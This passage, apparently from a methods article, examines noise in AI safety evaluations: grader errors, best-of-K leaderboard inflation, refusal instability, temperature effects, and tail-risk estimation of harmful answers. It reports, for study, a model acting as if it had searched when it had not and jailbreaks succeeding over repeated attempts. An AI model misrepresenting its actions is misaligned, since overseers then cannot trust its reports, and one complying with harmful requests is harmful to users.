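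Crayton found the problem in real data as well. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up messages that pressured them in different ways. An automatic scorer judged whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer agreed with a reference grader on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 replies, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 clean replies) under one kind of prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. A test across all six kinds of prompt could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

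A second check, on 300 matched cases, is more convincing. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With the reference grader, the difference was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. A second reference grader also gave 2.3 points. Two other comparisons kept their direction under all three graders. The check shows that the measured size of the effect depends on the grader. The 2.3 points could also be wrong, because the reference graders were themselves language models and no human checked the labels.

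The measured gap between two models can even change sign. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a grader marked two models' answers to mathematics questions with known answers. One model was 0.3 points more accurate, but it came out 4.6 points behind in the grader's marks because the grader was better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other.

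### Reporting the best result

A researcher can also produce a false finding from noise that affects every model equally, by trying several times and keeping the best result. Suppose a developer tests two equally good versions of a model and publishes the higher score. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. If both scores are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected distance is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13σ, so the published score is on average 0.56σ too high.

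For K versions, the chance that all the scores lie below a given point *z* (in standard deviations from the true value) is $\Phi(z)^K$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected gain follows from averaging over the highest score:

$$\text{expected gain} = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, K \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1} \, dz$$

where φ is the normal density. The integral has no simple solution for large K, but a computer can evaluate it easily. The last column assumes the 3-point standard deviation of the sycophancy study.

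| Results to choose from (K) | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain when σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher tries ten grader prompts on one model and reports the most striking result, as long as the results differ only by chance.

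The row for 27 matches a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. In a test of how much chance alone could contribute, two identical copies of another model were entered under different names. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

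How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested a gain of about 100 points. Arena, the company behind the site, replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. This is a fair objection because the gain is proportional to that spread, σ. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but a developer can still gain by publishing the higher score.

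In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, Arena argues more convincingly that variants of a model usually differ in quality and that finding the best one is a proper use of a benchmark. Only the part of the gain that comes from noise is false, and it fades as new votes come in. Arena has since said that when a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel, Arena will mark the winner's score as provisional until 2,000 votes have arrived after the release.

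Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 Arena comparisons to estimate the gain from choosing the best of K variants. With K = 27, the gain was 45 points with human votes, 56 if one language model with one prompt replaced the voters, and 32 if scores were averaged over three graders and five prompts. The 56-point figure applies to a hypothetical Arena with a single automatic grader, and to a sample with a median of only 163 comparisons per model, although Messing presents it in the discussion section as the inflation in Arena scores.

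Messing also projected the estimates to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch. The gain for human votes drops to 10 points, close to Arena's figure. With a single automatic grader, the gain is still 41 points, enough to make a model look as if it would win about 56% of its comparisons against an equally good model. With three graders and five prompts, the gain is 7 points. Scores on the real leaderboard therefore seem to have been inflated only modestly for models with the usual number of votes, but a leaderboard with one automatic grader would be much easier to exploit.

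Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the same freedom of choice in social science. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published research with 18 language models and several prompts for each task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it.

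Those percentages describe what a dishonest researcher could achieve. High figures are expected with so many combinations, since ninety independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The error rates for honest researchers are more worrying. A researcher who picked one reasonable combination at random would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates average false positives with missed or reversed effects. Mistakes were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold.

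Baumann and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so sampling had little to do with these errors, and rerunning the same model would not have exposed them. Purely random mislabelling does not seem to explain them either. Completely random labels produced false positives for only about 8% of the hypotheses with no real difference, compared with 26% for GPT-4o's labels. The most likely explanation is that the models made different mistakes in the two groups being compared, as in Crayton's example. The error rate fell as models became more capable, so today's best models may do better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier.

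An honest choice of model can also change the size of an estimated effect. Yang and Wang had eight language models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme worked, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human scores.

### What a larger test set can fix

The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* points out that a larger study reduces random error but not bias. Adding test items therefore reduces the noise of a single run, as long as each item has its own random draws. When scores within a conversation depend on each other, adding conversations helps, but adding turns to the same conversations soon stops helping.

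A larger sample does not reduce the distortion of a rare behaviour. The grader that turns 2% into 6.8% will do so with a thousand transcripts or a million. When the flip rates differ between models, a larger sample makes the false gap between them more convincing. The gap of 1.9 points is 1.6 standard errors with 1,000 transcripts per model and 5.1 with 10,000, so the larger study would report it as a firm result.

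Adding items or voters shrinks the gain from picking the best result only to the extent that the gain comes from variation among items or voters. The part that comes from choosing a grader or a prompt remains, which is why Messing's projection for a single automatic grader fell only from 56 points to 41. Messing also checked how often a 95% confidence interval from one grader and one prompt contained the average over all three graders and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but dropped to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around one grader's answer.

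## How much the tested model's own answers vary

Some of the variation between runs comes from the target model itself. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in twenty, its compliance rate is 5%, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Grader mistakes can also change the score when someone repeats the study, but those are errors to remove. Collecting more of the target's answers improves the estimate of its compliance rate, whereas a setting that stops the answers from varying removes part of what the study set out to measure.

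*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, gives an idea of how much variation the tested agent can contribute. Automated verifiers score the test, so grading should add little noise. Three runs of the same 60 cases produced 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks. These results are stable enough to distinguish a 44% failure rate from a 20% one, but an agent that resisted four more attacks than another in a single run might be no safer.

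### Larsen's refusal study

The most detailed measurements of this variation are in the October 2026 version of *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

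Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label *c* and *N* is the total. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its index is 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable. The flip rate in this study, the share of prompts that received more than one label, ranged from 18% to 28% over all 20 responses. The table shows the flip rate for the five responses at each temperature.

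| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

A flip rate defined this way depends on the number of responses per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time and otherwise complies, a set of five responses will include both a refusal and a compliant answer 23% of the time, and a set of twenty will 64% of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of responses per prompt are therefore not comparable.

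The instability is concentrated in certain kinds of request. For Llama, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Across the four models, the responses to more than half of the prompts that flipped varied only between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

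Some of the flips come from the grader. Larsen looked at prompts on which a model had produced exactly the same text under all five seeds at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 had 154 of these, and the grader gave mixed labels on 9 of them, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the grader alone. The real number is probably higher, because if the grader were equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. For Llama, the same check found only 1 inconsistent prompt in 643, which makes it more likely that the rise in Llama's flip rate from 5% to 24% comes from the model.

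To test how far one response can be trusted, Larsen also compared its label with the majority label of the five responses at the same temperature. For Llama, with a different grader, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth", but it rests on only five samples, including the response being checked, which raises the match rate. On a prompt where the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, a response agrees with the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a fresh group.

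The majority label is also an odd standard for safety, because a model that complies one time in five counts as refusing. Errors on single prompts largely cancel in a benchmark's overall score. If 90 of the 876 prompts were coin flips and the rest were fixed, the overall rate from one response per prompt would have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model, which is a real danger for individual prompts but a much smaller one for the average over a large set.

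### Larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Larsen's full design on the largest current models, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some evidence. Jordan collected prompts that six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, had refused once. Most came from tests of excessive caution, and Jordan left out the plainly harmful ones. Each model then received its refused prompts four more times at the provider's default settings. At least 399 of the 4,518 pairs of model and prompt (9%) produced both a refusal and a different kind of answer, with between 9 and 144 such pairs per model. Jordan counted a label only when two graders agreed on it, so grader noise should explain less of this variation than in Larsen's study.

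*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated runs of one prompt that asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was inconsistent even at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its web interface.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), most requests led to nearly constant refusal or nearly constant compliance. GPT-5.2 behaved consistently on 75% of requests and the Claude models on 87% to 89%. The wording of each request also varied, so these figures mix the effects of phrasing and sampling. The newer models, like Larsen's, seem steady on most requests and variable near the boundary, but the prompts in these studies differ too much to show whether the share of requests with variable answers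 has shrunk.

### What a test at temperature 0 misses

Many safety tests run the target model only at temperature 0, which *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's faults. Most users use the model at a higher temperature. This difference may not change the overall failure rate much. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to between 3.0% and 4.1% of one set of prompts at every temperature up to 1.0. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 gave 3.9% and 3.0%, so changing the temperature had hardly more effect than repeating the test.

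Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found similarly flat rates between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three models, including GPT-4o. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and 3% at 0.8. However, most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, and only 1.3% of the answers were harmful.

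Temperature affects the probability of a harmful answer to an individual prompt more than it affects the average across prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, estimated this probability separately for each of 100 prompts. The average was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the probabilities for individual prompts spread out as the temperature rose. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) pushes each prompt's probability towards 0 or 1. A test at that setting can therefore get the overall rate about right and still miss many of the prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers.

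Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how many such prompts there can be. They put 313 harmful questions to five small models. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. In 10,000 samples per question at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Phi-4's figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen 2.5 7B until about 1,000 samples per question, and to more after that.

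This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts, and 10,000 attempts would raise the figure at any setting that allows variation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature at 0.8. When Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 harmful requests once, none of their three graders found a failure. When it answered each request 100 times, one grader found failures on 50% of the requests, another on 80%, and a third, which only searched for refusal phrases, on 100%. An informal check by hand found failures on 42%.

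The graders disagree so much partly because taking the worst of many answers also picks up the graders' false alarms. If a grader flags one clean answer in 10,000, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 clean answers. Such errors could account for some of the 74% that Angell and colleagues report.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

If a model shows a behaviour with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

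$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model shows a behaviour in 5% of its answers, a researcher needs 14 samples for an even chance of seeing it at least once and 59 for a 95% chance. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, although the model is no less safe per answer.

The formula takes the failure rate for a single prompt, so using an average over prompts can mislead. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time overall. If every prompt has a 5% failure rate, 20 attempts per prompt will expose a failure on 64% of prompts. If instead 5% of prompts always fail and the others never do, 20 attempts will expose the same 5% that one attempt did. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat single-attempt and best-of-many rates as measures of different things, which researchers should not compare.

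*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, avoids assuming a common rate by running each case four times and working from the counts. If *m* of the four runs fail, the chance that *n* runs picked from them include a failure is

$$1 - \binom{4-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{4}{n}$$

If a case fails in one of four runs, two of those runs chosen at random will include the failure half the time. This method cannot estimate detection rates for more than four runs, and zero failures in four runs does not show that a case is safe.

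How much a clean record does establish follows from turning the first formula round. If *n* independent samples contain no cases, the highest rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works well once *n* is above about 30.

| Samples with no cases | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) |
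|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

In the study with fifty sycophancy scenarios, a model that never gave way could still have a true rate of nearly 6% across similar scenarios. In Larsen's data, about 3,050 of the 3,504 pairs of model and prompt had no full compliance in 20 responses. Any one of these pairs could have a true rate of full compliance as high as 14%, but it is unlikely that many of them do, because some would then have had at least one fully compliant response.

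The bound holds only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only 80%, the researcher has to divide the bound by 0.8. The bound also applies only to the population that the samples came from, so ten thousand answers to one prompt provide almost no information about how the model answers another.

### Forecasting what a small test cannot see

A developer with enough data can take a very large sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grader to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

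The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real service, which a larger sample would not have fixed. They also found that rates often changed more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A tested model's "true rate" in use may therefore not be fixed.

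Researchers sampled about 700,000 replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour after release. The rule of three would give a detection limit of about 0.0004%, but their limit was 0.003% because they required at least ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Even a sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

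Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate from small tests instead. For most of their experiments they did not wait for a bad answer to turn up. They read from the model's output the probability *p* that each query would produce a particular harmful text. They then took the ten most dangerous queries and fitted a straight line

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

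where 1/*n* is the share of queries at least as dangerous as the one in question. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and the largest sets that Jones and colleagues could check were about a thousand times the size of the test.

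Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a single query by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader labels answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely under the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer at that rate.

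The estimates also show that wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen 2.5 7B had a harmful-answer rate of 2 in 10,000, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 45%. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions on small models that do not reason before answering. Their method also requires the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on closed models.

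## How often a grader contradicts itself

A grader that reads the same transcript twice may give two different verdicts. Unlike variation in the target's answers, this variation is only error, and researchers can easily measure it by sending the grader the same input several times and comparing the verdicts. Published rates of contradiction range from about 0.1% to 50%, depending on the grader, how borderline the cases are, and how the study counts a change.

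### Three formats and their boundaries

A *pass/fail* grader reads one transcript and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the target gave in to the user. A *numerical* grader scores one transcript, often from 1 to 10. A *pairwise* grader reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

A pass/fail grader is at the boundary when it gives yes and no the same probability, and a pairwise grader is at the boundary when it rates the two answers as equally good. A numerical score has a boundary only when somebody compares it with a threshold or another score.

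Suppose a grader's scores for a transcript vary around their long-run mean with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the study counts any score above 5.5 as a failure. If the mean is 5.5, half of the scores count as failures. If the mean is 6.1, about 16% of scores fall below the threshold, and if it is 7.3, about one in 700 does. The grader is equally noisy in all three cases, but the noise often changes the verdict only when the mean is close to the threshold.

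Near-ties like those in Zhu and Zhang's audit also explain why some graders in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) changed their votes on which of two answers was safer, even at temperature 0. A changed vote may therefore mean only that the two answers are about equally safe, so it is not necessarily a defect. But it is misleading to report one of those votes as a firm preference.

A grader's stated confidence does not always indicate how close a case is to the boundary. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the order in which graders saw two answers, which is a larger disturbance than a rerun. GPT-6 changed 23 verdicts, all of which it had given with less than 90% confidence. Qwen3.5 had given 70% of its changed verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

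### What counts as a flip

Suppose a grader passes a certain transcript 80% of the time. The share of verdicts that go against the majority is 20%. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, because either one can be the odd one out. If *p* is the minority share and there are two possible verdicts, that chance is

$$2p(1-p)$$

or 32% here. And ten runs will include at least one pass and one fail 89% of the time. Different studies have called each of these numbers (20%, 32% and 89%) a flip rate.

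None of the three allows for agreement by luck. *Krippendorff's alpha* does:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between runs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. For ordered verdicts, such as scores, a version of alpha gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

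Correcting for chance matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader's runs disagree on 8% of transcripts. If it labels half of all transcripts positive, assigning those labels at random would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 0.84. If it labels only 5% positive, random assignment would produce 9.5% disagreement, so alpha is 0.16. A safety study could report 92% agreement in both cases, but in the second, only about one in five transcripts labelled positive in one run would be labelled positive again in another.

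### Three runs of three graders

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight graders three times each, with the same prompts and settings and sampling switched on. On the SummaC benchmark, the graders decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they compared two models' responses in a two-turn conversation and chose a winner or a tie.

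| Grader | Alpha on SummaC (pass/fail) | Alpha on MT-Bench (pairwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Every figure is below 0.8, though Qwen 3 comes close on SummaC. On a third benchmark, where the graders rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 reproduced their own ratings well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three graders did so poorly for fluency. So a grader's consistency depends about as much on the question as on the choice of grader. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that newer and larger models are more consistent, but their data support only the claim about newer models, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least consistent and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen the most.

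On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. In the remaining 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs picked at random would disagree on at least 25.8% of all comparisons. Many of the comparisons with mixed verdicts were probably close. Human raters reached an alpha of only 0.478 on the same benchmark, although that measures agreement between people, not whether one person would repeat a verdict.

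Despite the low alphas, the graders' overall accuracy on SummaC varied little between single runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.3 for Qwen 3.

### Fifty trials per question

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer questions and many more repetitions. The study had 29 tasks in areas such as coding, ethics and mathematics, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and also scored each answer separately 50 times. The test was deliberately hard, since both answers were usually good, with average scores above 9 out of 10.

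The flip rate in this study is the share of verdicts on a question that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for one grader and 13.9% for the other, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because the flips were concentrated in a few questions. Eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each grader. In the per-question results, 11 questions never flipped for GPT-4o-mini and 14 never flipped for GPT-4.1-mini (the paper's summary gives 8 and 10). One reasoning question reached 56%, which is above the 50% limit for two options because graders could also call a tie.

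Yagubyan concludes that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, but that treats the minority share as the chance that two runs disagree. Applying 2*p*(1 − *p*) to each question and then averaging gives about 18% for both graders, or more than one in six. (Applying the formula to the overall mean of 13.6% would give 23.5%, which is too high, because most questions are either very stable or close to a coin flip.)

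The order of the answers is a more serious problem. Yagubyan randomised the order between trials, so a verdict could change because of sampling or because the answers had swapped places. A grader that always chose the first answer would pick each model about half the time, and its flip rate would be close to 50% even though its choices were not random.

The recorded verdicts are also ambiguous, because the paper uses "A" for both the answer shown first and GPT-4o-mini's answer. The order was random, so A cannot always be both. If A is GPT-4o-mini's answer, the paper's evidence of bias towards the first position (A won on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the grader) may only show that this grader prefers its own answers. If A is the answer shown first, a steady preference for one model's answer would appear as flipping. The 13.6% figure is not a clean estimate of sampling noise under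 either reading.

The same doubt applies to the results at temperature 0, where the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan describes this test as a repeat of the pairwise comparison with ten trials per question, and doesn't mention fixing the order of the answers. One question still had a flip rate of 50% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to serving nondeterminism. That may be right, but a completely deterministic grader that favoured the first position would also produce 50% if the order was swapped in half the trials. The drop from temperature 1 is also slightly exaggerated, because the minority share tends to be lower with fewer trials. For a fair coin, it averages 44% over 50 trials and 38% over ten.

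The separate scores avoid the problem of order because the grader saw one answer at a time. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores gives almost no information about which answer is better. Yagubyan calculates that 45% of the variance in scores was noise within questions. That share would be smaller in a test with both good and bad answers, because real variation would increase while the noise stayed the same.

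### A safety tool at its default setting

Yagubyan chose temperature 1 to study it, but a researcher can also use it by accident. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, publishes aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluations. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that aisev called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. On items near the pass/fail boundary, the grader's verdicts disagreed up to about 50% of the time over 20 runs. With two possible verdicts, 50% is about the maximum for either the minority share or the chance that two runs disagree, so the least consistent items were about as likely to pass as to fail on any given run.

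Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls, covering two providers and five sampling configurations. Of seven borderline items, one or two still changed verdict between runs even when the grader could choose only its most likely token. Because the items were selected for being borderline, the result does not provide an estimate of how many verdicts would change in a real aisev evaluation. It does show that a safety tool can report a pass or a fail that the next run would reverse, with no warning in the output. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so users of those graders cannot set it to 0.

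The best figures for an ordinary set of cases at temperature 0 come from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026). Ayyagari, who works at Google, kept ten models' answers and their order fixed and had each of four graders judge them ten times. The flip rate, the chance that two runs disagree, was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest, 9.7%. These may be underestimates, because the service could have returned some stored replies instead of running the grader again.

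The flips were again concentrated in some of the comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on about 87% of the comparisons, and on the other 13% two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The graders differed mainly in how many comparisons they gave mixed verdicts on. On those comparisons, the chance that two runs of the same grader disagreed was between 34% and 40% for every grader.

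*Jagged Judges* (2026) mentions a similar range, with 2% to 9% of frontier graders' verdicts changing when a request was repeated at temperature 0 or a random string was inserted into the prompt. Some newer graders may be more consistent. JEV, the grader introduced in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests, though by the rule of three the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 3%.

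### Why averages hold still

A 5% flip rate sounds alarming for a study that hopes to detect a difference of a few points. But over many items the flips largely cancel, as they do in a target model's answers. For one transcript with a pass probability of *p*, the variance of a single verdict is *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the chance that two runs disagree. If *d* is the average chance of disagreement over *n* transcripts, and the flips are independent, the share of passes therefore varies between gradings with a standard deviation of

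$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

If *d* is 5%, regrading one model's 50 transcripts in the sycophancy study would move its score by about 2.2 points. With 500 transcripts, the score would move by about 0.7 points.

Yagubyan calculates that a benchmark with 100 questions and one verdict per question would contain about 14 wrong outcomes, enough to reverse rankings when models are up to 10 points apart. With *d* at 18%, however, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3 points for each model's score and 4.2 points for the difference between two scores. Noise of that size would reverse a true gap of 10 points in about 1% of runs and a true gap of 3 points in about a quarter of them.

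Ayyagari's data can be used to check the formula. Two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Given Gemini's flip rate, they should swap places in a little over a third of runs, and they did so in four of ten. Gemini's rankings of models further apart hardly changed. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs.

Other studies also find that average scores change little when grading is repeated. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the company MiroMind for systems that write research reports, had the same grader score four systems on 30 tasks three times. The overall scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points. The ranking was the same each time, but it was unlikely to change because neighbouring systems were more than 2 points apart. The order did change for the quality of the written report, where OpenAI's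 system led Google's by 0.3 points in the first run and 0.2 in the second, then trailed it by 0.2 in the third. Scores for factual accuracy varied more, by up to 3.7 points for one system, which *MiroEval* attributes to the web searches that the grader runs while checking claims.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test suite that had two small Qwen models compare answers to 650 questions. One of its measures is the share of answer pairs on which a grader's verdict depends on the order of the answers. Over ten complete runs, this share had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.26 for the larger. Feng and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the measure is reliable, but a grader's rate of inconsistency can be both stable and high. In a separate sample of 1,120 pairs, the smaller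 model's verdicts were inconsistent 44% of the time when the order changed.

Rankings can also stay stable when individual scores vary widely. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a reply's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the mean scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. Averaging five scores helped keep the correlation stable, as did using replies from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

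The alarming and reassuring results are compatible because single verdicts near a boundary are unstable, while averages over many items are stable. A ranking is only as stable as the order of its two closest models. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a verdict, but the top five models in its ranking still differed in at least 36% of the pairs of runs that Ayyagari compared, because the fifth and sixth models were practically tied.

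The cancelling depends on the flips being independent, and sometimes they are not. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the model Kimi K3 graded the same 100 replies four times at temperature 0 and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. In the last three passes, 18 replies received mixed verdicts, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for the total. The totals of 46, 49 and 52 roughly fit that, but the fall from 57 to 46 is too large. Something probably shifted many verdicts in the same direction, possibly the grading set-up, in which Kimi K3 read each reply in a shuffled pool with other models' replies. If a whole pass can be lenient or strict, adding more replies to it will not average that out.

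### Voting and averaging

A researcher who collects several verdicts per transcript can combine them by majority vote or by averaging. Both reduce noise, but they estimate different things.

An average of pass/fail verdicts estimates the probability that the grader fails the transcript. Averaged over the study, it gives the same rate that single verdicts would give in the long run, only with less noise. If the grader reads each transcript *k* times, the standard deviation from regrading shrinks to

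$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2nk}}$$

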